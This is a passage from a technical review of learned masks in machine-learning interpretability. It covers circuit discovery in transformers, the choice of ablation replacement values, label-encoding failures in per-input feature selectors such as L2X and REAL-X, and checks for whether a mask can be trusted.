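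Masks for two tasks can also show which parts the tasks share. *NeuroSurgeon* (2023), which presents a software library for this kind of analysis, masks a two-layer transformer once for addition and once for multiplication. Each mask removes most of the network, but the two subnetworks that remain overlap almost completely in the first layer's feed-forward block.

### Gates on connections

A mask over attention heads keeps or removes each head's entire output, while a mask over connections can keep a head's link to one later part and cut its links to the rest, so it also shows the route information takes. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) used hard concrete gates to train masks over the connections in frozen language models.

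The largest model Bhaskar and colleagues pruned was CodeLlama-13B, which has about 13 billion parameters. Pruning it required 32 H100 processors. On small datasets their method is slower than edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients without training any gates. They suggest running edge attribution patching first to narrow the search. Even very sparse circuits in large models can have hundreds of connections, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers also warn that a circuit can match the model's output perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes it.

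### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson propose a different way to train gates on connections. As in DiffMask, a gate value of z mixes the original signal with a replacement value. For an on-off gate, training needs to know the loss with the connection intact minus the loss with it removed. This difference equals the average slope of the loss between the two:

loss(z = 1) − loss(z = 0) = average of loss′(z) for z drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

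The slope at a single random strength is therefore an unbiased estimate of the effect of removing the connection. In the earlier example, where the loss is (z − 0.6)², straight-through gradients left the gate open 60 percent of the time. The slope of this loss is 2(z − 0.6), which averages −0.2 over uniform draws. This equals the loss with the gate open minus the loss with it closed (0.16 − 0.36), so gradient descent opens the gate fully.

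One run of the network gives the slopes for all connections at once, but each slope is exact only if the other connections are fully on or off. Uniform gradient sampling therefore leaves only some gates partly open at any time. If θ is the current probability that a connection belongs to the circuit, its gate takes a random strength with probability θ(1 − θ) and is otherwise 0 or 1. The gate is partly open in 25 percent of draws at θ = 0.5 and in fewer than 5 percent at θ = 0.95. A hard concrete gate at log α = 0 is partly open in 66 percent of draws.

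These are still stochastic gates, with a different distribution. A hard concrete gate also samples slopes at random strengths, but weights them unevenly. At log α = 0, slopes near half strength count about 1.8 times as much as slopes near 0 or 1. Li and Janson argue that hard concrete gates work mainly because they roughly approximate the uniform average, and less because of the L0 penalty. Some recent masks over internal parts have no noise, including Huang and colleagues' deterministic pruning and Arora and colleagues' ranking.

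Li and Janson compared the methods on two tasks for GPT-2 small. In the first, a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and Mary gave something to someone, and the model should complete it with "John". In the second, the model completes the year in which an event ended, which must be later than the year it began. They measured the loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

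Uniform gradient sampling found circuits with a lower loss than hard concrete gates did at every circuit size, on both tasks and with all four replacement methods tested. On the names task, one circuit had 385 connections (1.2 percent of the total) and a loss of 0.22. ACDC, an older method that tests connections one by one and removes those with little effect, needed about twice as many connections for a similar loss.

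With uniform sampling, all but a handful of gates also reached probabilities close to 0 or 1. After 10,000 batches, many hard concrete gates still had parameters near zero, so they were neither clearly open nor clearly closed, although including their connections usually made little difference to the loss. Li and Janson also ran the Edge Pruning code on its own test settings, where it did no better than their version of hard concrete gates. A poor implementation is therefore a less likely reason for the gap, but Li and Janson designed the winning method, and the comparison covers only one small model.

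### Choosing what replaces a removed part

Replacing a part's output can raise the loss for two reasons, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. The rest of the model loses information it needs (deletion) or receives false information from the replacement (spoofing). Suppose a model must tell two equally common inputs apart and relies entirely on one part. If the part's information is removed, the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the part's value is replaced with its value from the other input, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0, and the loss is infinite. Only the loss of 0.69 measures how much the model needs the part's information.

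Li and Janson's solution, optimal ablation, replaces the part's output with the constant a* that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(output with the part set to a, original output).

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, a*, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. Gradient descent finds a*, starting from the part's average value. DiffMask similarly learns a replacement vector for tokens.

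The choice of replacement value makes a large difference. On the names task, for the median head or feed-forward block, the increase in loss under optimal ablation was 11 percent of the increase from replacing the part with zero and 33 percent of the increase from replacing it with its average. Most of a part's apparent importance under zero replacement can therefore come from the replacement itself. With 1,000 connections, the best circuit's loss was 62 percent lower with optimal constants than with averages.

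Counterfactual replacement is a popular alternative. It runs the model on a paired input, such as the same sentence with different names, and copies the values of the removed parts from that run. This removes only the information that differs between the two inputs, but the inputs must line up word for word. "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" don't, because the extra word shifts the words after it. Optimal constants need no paired inputs, and at 1,000 connections they gave a loss 32 percent lower than counterfactual values did.

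Researchers had already worked out circuits for both tasks by hand, and the replacement also affects how well these compare with learned circuits. With optimal constants, the best learned circuit of the same size had a loss 29 percent lower than the manual one on the names task and 42 percent lower on the year task. With the other replacements, learned circuits with fewer connections had losses 70 to 85 percent lower. If the manual circuits contain most of the important parts, as Li and Janson believe, the larger gaps are mostly due to spoofing.

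A learned constant could also steer the model towards the right answer. Li and Janson limited this risk by learning one constant per part rather than one per connection. They also fitted constants to random circuits of a similar size. On the names task, the random circuits had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for the learned circuit, so constants alone cannot produce the behaviour. However, the learned circuit came from a search over connections and constants together, which has more freedom than fitting constants to a random circuit, so the test doesn't completely rule out help from the constants.

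### Learned masks and attribution scores in MIB

MIB, the 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods for finding circuits on the same models and tasks. It defines a circuit's faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(nothing kept))/(m(full model) − m(nothing kept)),

where m measures how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the answer for the paired input. The benchmark computes this at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and reports the area between the resulting curve and 1. A score of 0 means that the circuits match the full model at every size.

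Uniform gradient sampling, which used counterfactual replacement, was the only learned mask over connections in the comparison. On the names task, it scored 0.03 for both GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5 0.5B, while random circuits scored above 0.7. The leading attribution method, a form of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over five steps, scored 0.03 for GPT-2 small and 0.02 for Qwen. On a multiple-choice task in Qwen, the learned mask scored 0.20 and the attribution method 0.08. Mueller and colleagues could not run the mask on the larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, because it needed too much memory.

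The score barely reflects how a method does on very sparse circuits, though. Sizes between 20 and 100 percent of the connections make up four-fifths of the area, and sizes below 2 percent make up only a fiftieth. A method would also score about 0.03 if its circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 2 percent and everything from 5 percent on. The 385-connection circuit that Li and Janson found is in the range that barely affects the score. MIB's ranking therefore doesn't contradict their finding that learned masks do well at high sparsity.

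The benchmark also includes a small transformer trained to implement a known circuit. A method's score on this model is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one from outside it. The learned mask scored 0.74, and the best attribution method 0.81. Testing each connection by replacing its value scored 0.28, which is worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, or that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. Learned masks do consider many connections together, but the one tested still scored below the best attribution method.

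Mueller and colleagues found that circuits discovered with optimal constants did worse than those discovered with counterfactual values. They expected this because the benchmark evaluates all circuits with counterfactual values. They also combined the constants with attribution scores instead of training them together with a mask, so the result does not test Li and Janson's full method.

### Masks over learned features

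Heads and neurons may be the wrong units for a mask if a single neuron takes part in several unrelated computations. Sparse-autoencoder features are an alternative, but on MIB's science questions, masks over these features located Gemma's answer less well than masks over neurons. Mueller and colleagues made the same comparison for the correct answer's position in the list of choices, which a model may work out first and then use to look up the letter.

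If a mask has found the features for the position, copying them from another question should make the model choose the letter at that question's position. Averaged over layers, this worked with masks over neurons 69 percent of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 63 percent in Gemma 2 2B. With masks over autoencoder features, it worked 55 and 54 percent of the time. Masks over principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most, did slightly better than masks over neurons, at 72 and 64 percent.

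The autoencoders therefore didn't make the position easier to isolate either, at least on this measure. The result applies only to these particular features and a mask's ability to select among them. A human might still find the features easier to interpret than neurons.

### Whether one circuit describes a whole task

Each of these circuits comes from a set of examples that a researcher chose to represent a task. A single mask for the whole set makes sense if the model handles all the examples in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when it does not. They selected connections by attribution scores rather than learned gates, keeping the top 5 percent.

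They first deliberately mixed addition with a task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A circuit from an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, so its faithfulness gave no sign that it combined two mechanisms. Of its connections, 28 percent were in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the one for addition, 55 percent only in the one for boxes and 2 percent in neither.

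A global mask with learned gates would probably combine them too, because its average loss rises if it drops connections that either half of the examples needs.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example with active or passive sentences, and checked whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one transferred in 86 and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

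Any loss of faithfulness greater than the sampling noise counted as a failure, so some of the 86 one-way pairs may differ only slightly. Results also varied by task, and all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions. The overlap between the circuits' connections would not have predicted these outcomes well. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

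Rai and colleagues propose sorting examples into groups with similar attribution scores and finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms that need further testing. Finding one circuit per group is a compromise between a global mask and a separate mask for every input.

The number of circuits a task has also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each subtask, he measured the effect of removing each connection in Gemma 2 2B, again without learned gates, and compared the rankings of the connections across subtasks. If two circuits count as the same when their rank correlation is at least 0.4, all the subtasks form a single family. At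 a threshold of 0.6 there are about five families, including one where the first number is longer and one where the second number is longer. As the threshold approaches 1, each subtask forms its own family.

The families at 0.6 correspond to differences in behaviour. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model with one general method should do equally well whichever number comes first. Gemma was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, and for some pairs of lengths the order changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

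## Tests of whether a mask can be trusted

A circuit can reproduce a model's output on a whole set of examples and still combine two separate mechanisms, so a high score does not guarantee a good description. Per-input masks can mislead more directly, because the mask itself can encode the answer for the predictor.

### Masks that carry the answer

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) demonstrated the problem with L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together. For each input, the selector makes k draws from a concrete distribution, which extends the binary concrete variable to a choice among many options, and keeps the features it draws. After training on MNIST with k set to 1, the predictor correctly classified 96.0 percent of the digits from a single pixel of each image. A network that received all 784 pixels reached 97.8 percent.

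The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well. But the selector receives the whole image, so it can recognise the digit and then open a pixel whose position stands for it, such as one near the top for a 7 or near the bottom for a 2. The predictor only has to learn which positions go with which digit. Identifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.3 bits, and the position of one pixel out of 784 can carry up to 9.6. L2X multiplies the image by the mask, so opening a black pixel looks the same as opening nothing. The selector therefore has to open a lit pixel, but it still has plenty to choose from.

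The training objective favours this code. With ten equally common digits, a predictor with no information about the digit has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30, and the code brings that close to zero with one open gate. If the predictor needed 30 pixels to recognise a digit from their brightness, the code would lower the sparsity penalty by 29λ per image.

Jethani and colleagues prove a general version. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty rises with every open gate, then the best solution opens at most one gate per input. D features give D masks with exactly one open gate, so every class can have its own mask. A further result covers labels that the input only partly determines, where each mask can stand for a different set of class probabilities. Even with at most two open gates, 784 pixels allow about 308,000 masks.

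The proofs assume on-off gates like those of INVASE, a similar method that uses an L0 penalty and trains its selector with REINFORCE and a baseline. But the code needs only a mask that varies with the input and a predictor trained alongside it. Per-input hard concrete and Gaussian gates meet both conditions, and a partly open gate can carry extra information in how far it is open. The per-input masks on TOX-171 that kept a median of one feature may have been such a code, since the objective would have favoured that kind of mask.

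### Features that decide which others matter

A second lemma concerns features whose only role is to determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues test it on three synthetic problems with 11 independent, normally distributed inputs. In the first, the label depends on x₁ and x₂ if x₁₁ is negative, and on x₃ to x₆ otherwise. Every label depends on x₁₁, which later work calls a switch feature. But the predictor can determine which rule applies from whether the mask keeps x₁ and x₂ or x₃ to x₆. Leaving out x₁₁ therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, and it lowers the penalty by λ on every example. The lemma states that the best solution leaves out such a feature whenever each rule uses a different set of features.

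Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain whose blood is tested for troponin, a marker of heart injury. If the troponin level is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the risk of death, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A mask could keep the relevant images in both cases yet always omit the troponin result, even though that result determined which images were relevant.

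The replacement value can also act as the code. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, imagine a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25 degrees. If the temperature's gate closes on every warm day and a closed gate replaces the temperature with 0, the predictor can learn that 0 means warm. The gate then opens only on cold days, although temperature decides the outcome every day. They prove that a mask can omit a switch feature in this way for at least the share of examples that fall in the feature's most common range. For x₁₁, which is negative half the time, that share is 50 percent.

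In Ellinson and colleagues' experiments on the same three problems, INVASE identified x₁₁ as important in about 51 percent of examples and L2X in about 58 percent. INVASE found between 83 and 90 percent of all the relevant features. When they corrected its errors on x₁₁ by hand, this rose to at least 99.8 percent, so nearly all of its misses were on x₁₁.

Jethani and colleagues found lower rates, 38 to 47 percent for INVASE and 24 to 62 percent for L2X, although their lemma predicts zero. They attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and, in L2X, to budgets large enough to include x₁₁ without an added penalty.

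### EVAL-X and REAL-X

One test is to train a new predictor on the masked inputs and measure its accuracy. This test rewards masks that encode the label, because the new predictor can learn the code as easily as the old one did. *Don't be fooled* (2023) also warns that retraining can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the locations of the removed features.

EVAL-X, the alternative that Jethani and colleagues propose, is a predictor trained on random masks that keep each feature with probability 0.5, whatever the input. Because these masks contain no information about the label, the predictor can learn only from the values of the remaining features. The user then tests EVAL-X on inputs masked by the selector. If it is much less accurate than the selector's own predictor, the selector's masks were probably encoding part of the label.

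The proposed remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way. It trains only the selector on the selector's masks, so the predictor cannot learn a code from them. REAL-X uses on-off gates and the REBAR estimator, which uses a binary concrete variable to reduce the variance of REINFORCE's gradient estimates. For comparison, BASE-X uses the same gates and estimator but trains the predictor jointly with the selector. The table gives accuracy on MNIST in percent.

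| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |

L2X falls to the accuracy of a predictor that always guesses the most common digit. The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X is good evidence that joint training causes the problem, because little else differs between them.

The exact figures are less reliable. Random masks over 784 pixels keep 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so EVAL-X almost never trains on a mask with only a few open pixels. Some of each drop may come from testing it on such masks. INVASE kept nearly the same pixels for every digit, and a nearly constant mask can't carry much information about the label, so this difference between training and testing may explain much of its fall to 50.3 percent. It can't explain the L2X result, since no evaluator could reach 96 percent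 accuracy from the brightness of one pixel.

The mismatch disappears with 11 features because all 2,048 masks are equally likely in training. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the synthetic problems against 2,048 separate models, one for each mask. EVAL-X gave AUROC values (the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) between 0.001 and 0.027 lower than the separate models did. REAL-X ranked first under both evaluations.

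REAL-X selected the switch feature in every example of all three problems. It found 94 to 98 percent of the relevant features, while no other method found more than 86 percent. But 3 to 11 percent of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1 to 3 percent for INVASE.

However, EVAL-X's accuracy is a weak test of whether a mask is missing the switch feature. On the first problem, L2X selected the switch feature, x₁₁, in only 24 percent of examples, yet its masks scored 68.4 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for REAL-X. The difference is clearer in AUROC, which was 0.742 for L2X and 0.774 for REAL-X.

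The chest X-ray test used 5,600 images, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. A model given the full image was 78 percent accurate, and every method's own predictor reached at least 73 percent. On EVAL-X, the masks from L2X, INVASE and BASE-X scored between 51.7 and 54.0 percent, which is not reliably different from guessing with only 300 test images. REAL-X did better, and in the published examples its masks followed the edges of the heart, which doctors use for the diagnosis.

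Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This ranking measures how useful the regions are to a doctor, which may differ from what a predictor relies on, but it shows that the other masks left out parts of the image that a person would need.

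### Codes that pass the test

A selector can also choose features by their values. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "dull". If the selector has already classified the review as negative, it can keep "dull" and hide "superb". EVAL-X will then predict a negative review, because "dull" suggests one. The mask passes the test even though it hides the evidence for a positive review.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows in practice that selected words can encode a label and still pass the EVAL-X test. One of its methods keeps the words most strongly associated with the intended label. On a dataset of film reviews, ten words gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7 percent, high enough that the test would not flag a code. Another method, which trains four stand-ins for the evaluator and searches for words that make them predict the intended label, passed with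 50 or more words.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) use conditional dependence to give a general definition of encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Encoding occurs when, among inputs with the same values for certain features, the label is distributed differently where the method selected those features than where it did not. The selection then carries information about the label that the values do not. In the review example, "dull" appears in some positive reviews too, but the selector keeps it only when the review is negative. The definition covers both this case and the one-pixel code. Puli and colleagues also report that explanations generated by a language model encode, so the problem is not limited to trained selectors.

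### Which designs are exposed

A global mask is the same for every example, so the predictor can't infer an example's label from it. The noise in the gates doesn't change this, because it is independent of the input. The global masks for MADELON, METABRIC and the blood cells can still include the wrong features, but not as a way to encode the labels.

A mask that depends on context can carry any information the context contains. In the rotated digits of Sristi and colleagues, the angle is unrelated to whether the digit is a 4 or a 9, so the mask can't reveal which digit it is. But it can reveal the context itself. In one of their synthetic problems, a context variable takes four values. The outcome depends on x₁ and x₂ for two of the values and on x₃ and x₄ for the other two, with a different formula for each value.

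The predictor in that experiment never received the context variable, yet the model explained 87.4 percent of the variance. A predictor with information about which pair mattered, but not which formula applied, could explain about 87 percent, so the mask evidently supplied that information. The weighted version, whose multipliers can also indicate the formula, explained 99.6 percent. Passing context information through the mask does no harm when the user chose the context and knows it matters. Someone who saw only the masks would miss the context's influence, just as they could miss a switch feature that a mask omits.

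Training per-input masks jointly with the predictor does nothing to ensure that the masks can be trusted, so conclusions drawn from them on real data need a separate check. One example is the finding that the masks for 1.2 percent of breast cancer patients kept only a lymph node ratio.

A frozen predictor cannot learn a code, because its weights don't change. The selector can still exploit whatever the model already responds to, and a learned replacement vector, as in DiffMask, gives it another way to do so. The frozen model also receives inputs unlike any in its training data. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes both problems: codes in joint training, and artifacts when a classifier trained on natural data receives masked inputs. Freezing the predictor to fix the first problem tends to introduce the second.

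### What replaces a removed feature

Replacing pixels in an image with zero normally turns them black. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) describes a typical artifact, in which ResNet classifiers become more likely to predict a maze or a crossword when random square patches of a photograph turn black.

One study measured ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet as the share of removed patches rose from none to all. Average accuracy over that range was 18 percent when the patches were replaced with black, 24 percent with grey (the dataset's average colour), and 58 percent with layer masking, the method the study proposed. Much of a patch's apparent importance can therefore come from the colour used to cover it rather than from the loss of its content.

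Layer masking is designed to run a network on an irregularly shaped image. At every layer, it sets the hidden region to zero, then fills a thin border along the edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values so that the edge doesn't look like a real contour. It then passes a smaller mask to the next layer. The method works for convolutional networks without retraining, while a vision transformer can drop the hidden patches from its input.

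The outline of a mask can reveal the object it hides. For example, a classifier can still recognize sunglasses from a blacked-out region of the same shape. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid the main object in each image, then cut the same mask into four pieces and moved each to the opposite corner. Both versions hide equally large areas, but only the first has the object's outline. Among the masking methods compared, layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the rearranged one, which indicates that the model relied least on the outline under layer masking. With a frozen model, a selector could preserve a prediction by giving its mask the object's outline.

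Training a model on images with grey patches makes grey less disruptive, but it doesn't remove the effect of the mask's outline. For images of sunglasses, a ResNet-50 trained this way still relied on the mask's shape when the fill was black or grey.

The replacement also changed the explanations. LIME, a common attribution method, hides random sets of image segments and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. In a picture of a dog and a cat, LIME with black or grey replacement marked parts of the cat as evidence for the prediction "Bernese mountain dog". With layer masking, the explanation matched the two animals much better.

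Balasubramanian and Feizi ran LIME with three ways of masking patches, removed the 20 patches it ranked highest in each of 512 images, and measured the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy was 70 percent when LIME had masked patches with black, 61 percent with grey and 33 percent with layer masking, so layer masking found patches that mattered more to the classifier. The final removal used grey, which if anything should have favoured grey masking. They also report that layer masking agreed better with the outlines of the objects, but this is weaker evidence because a classifier may rely on the background.

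A generative model can fill the hole with something realistic, an approach that Balasubramanian and Feizi credit to Chang and colleagues (2019). They object that it can restore what the mask removed. If the mask hides a dog's snout, the most likely completion is another snout, so the classifier's prediction barely changes and the snout looks unimportant. That result is reasonable if the question is how much the snout adds to what the rest of the dog already reveals, but it can be misleading if the question is whether the classifier used the snout.

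### Averaging over several replacements

In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) draw several plausible replacements for the features a mask removes and average the model's predictions, a method they call multiple imputation. Suppose a model accepts an application when x₁ + x₂ is positive, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The mask keeps only x₁, which equals 1. Replacing x₂ with 0 gives certain acceptance, so x₂ looks unnecessary. Averaging over random draws of x₂ gives an 84 percent probability of acceptance, which shows that x₂ still matters.

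The choice of constant has large effects. Senetaire and colleagues repeated the third synthetic problem with constants from −10 to 9. Accuracy and selection quality both fell sharply when the constant was outside −1 to 1, even with a predictor trained on random masks as in REAL-X. Jethani and colleagues had recommended a value that the feature never takes, so that the predictor can tell a closed gate from a real measurement. That advice makes sense in theory, but networks evidently learn poorly from such inputs.

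Senetaire and colleagues placed an MNIST digit and a picture of clothing side by side in random order, with the digit as the label. Any open gate on the clothing is an error, because the clothing carries no information about the digit. About 19 percent of a digit's pixels are lit, so selecting roughly 10 percent of the combined image should be enough. At about that share, multiple imputation selected fewer clothing pixels than either joint training with zero imputation or REAL-X, while keeping accuracy high.

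The result doesn't hold on every dataset. On photographs of faces labelled as smiling or not, where the gates should open around the mouth, multiple imputation and constants did about equally well.

Hide&Seek uses random replacements to make joint training safe. Its selector outputs a number m between 0 and 1 for each feature, without noise, and the predictor receives

m × original value + (1 − m) × random draw,

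where the draw comes from the values that the feature takes in the data. A closed gate therefore looks like an ordinary measurement, and no fixed value can come to mean "warm". The penalty weight λ starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the predictor can learn before the gates begin to close.

In a typical run, Hide&Seek identified the switch feature in all examples of the three synthetic problems. It found 97 to 99 percent of the relevant features, and 3 to 4 percent of its selections were wrong. REAL-X found 88 to 98 percent, and 4 to 15 percent of its selections were wrong. Hide&Seek ran in 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

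Hide&Seek did worse on real measurements. Ellinson and colleagues took credit card records, in which customers' monthly bills and payments are highly correlated, and generated labels by the same rules, with age as the switch. Between 28 and 39 percent of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant. Because it draws each replacement separately, it can combine a very large bill with a series of tiny ones, which the real data would rarely contain.

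Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible in theory when gates are strictly on or off and each replacement value is drawn conditional on the kept features. Hide&Seek meets neither condition exactly. For example, a half-open gate averages two independent values, which halves the variance, and a predictor could in principle detect this.

Even the ideal version lets a selector choose features by their values. Suppose x₁ is a fair coin flip that equals the label and x₂ is an unrelated coin flip. The selector could keep x₂ when it matches the label and let a random draw replace it otherwise, so the x₂ that the predictor receives would match the label in 75 percent of examples. This would not work with a predictor trained on random masks, because it would have learned that x₂ does not help predict the label. Keeping x₁ is the better choice here, but when many features determine the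 label together, a selector might do better with such tricks than by keeping them all.

### Checks to run on a mask

Each of the following checks looks for a different failure, so passing one says little about the others.

- Train a small classifier to predict the label from the gate values alone, without the features. If it does no better than chance, the positions of the open gates don't name the label. If it succeeds, the mask may be a code, but not necessarily. Masks that keep a different marker gene for each type of brain cell also reveal the type, although the genes are real markers.
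- Score the masks with a predictor trained on random masks. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the positions carried the label. The random masks should include some that are as sparse as the selector's, or the drop may only mean that the evaluator has never met such inputs.
- Generate labels for the real inputs by a rule in which one known column decides which others matter, as Ellinson and colleagues did with age. This detects missing switch features, which accuracy hardly registers.
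- Attach irrelevant content to each input, such as the picture of clothing next to the digit, and count the gates that open on it. With a fixed budget, some may open there only because the method has to use up its allowance.
- Learn the mask again with a different replacement value. Features that stay in the mask only under zeros may be there because zero is an unnatural input. For images, inverting the colours is a cheap version, since it turns every zero from black to white without changing the content.
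- For an image mask on a frozen model, cut the mask into pieces and rearrange them. If accuracy falls much further than the newly hidden content can explain, the model was probably reading the outline.
- Change only the hidden content and recompute the mask. If closed gates reopen, as they did in the gated medical vision model, the choice of what to hide depended on what was hidden.
- Learn a mask for a control model that had no reason to use the feature in question. *Feature salience* (2026) ran a check of this kind on attribution methods, using images with and without a watermark. Importance scores in the watermarked area rose for every method, however the researchers had trained the model. A mask that looks the same for both models describes the images and not the model.
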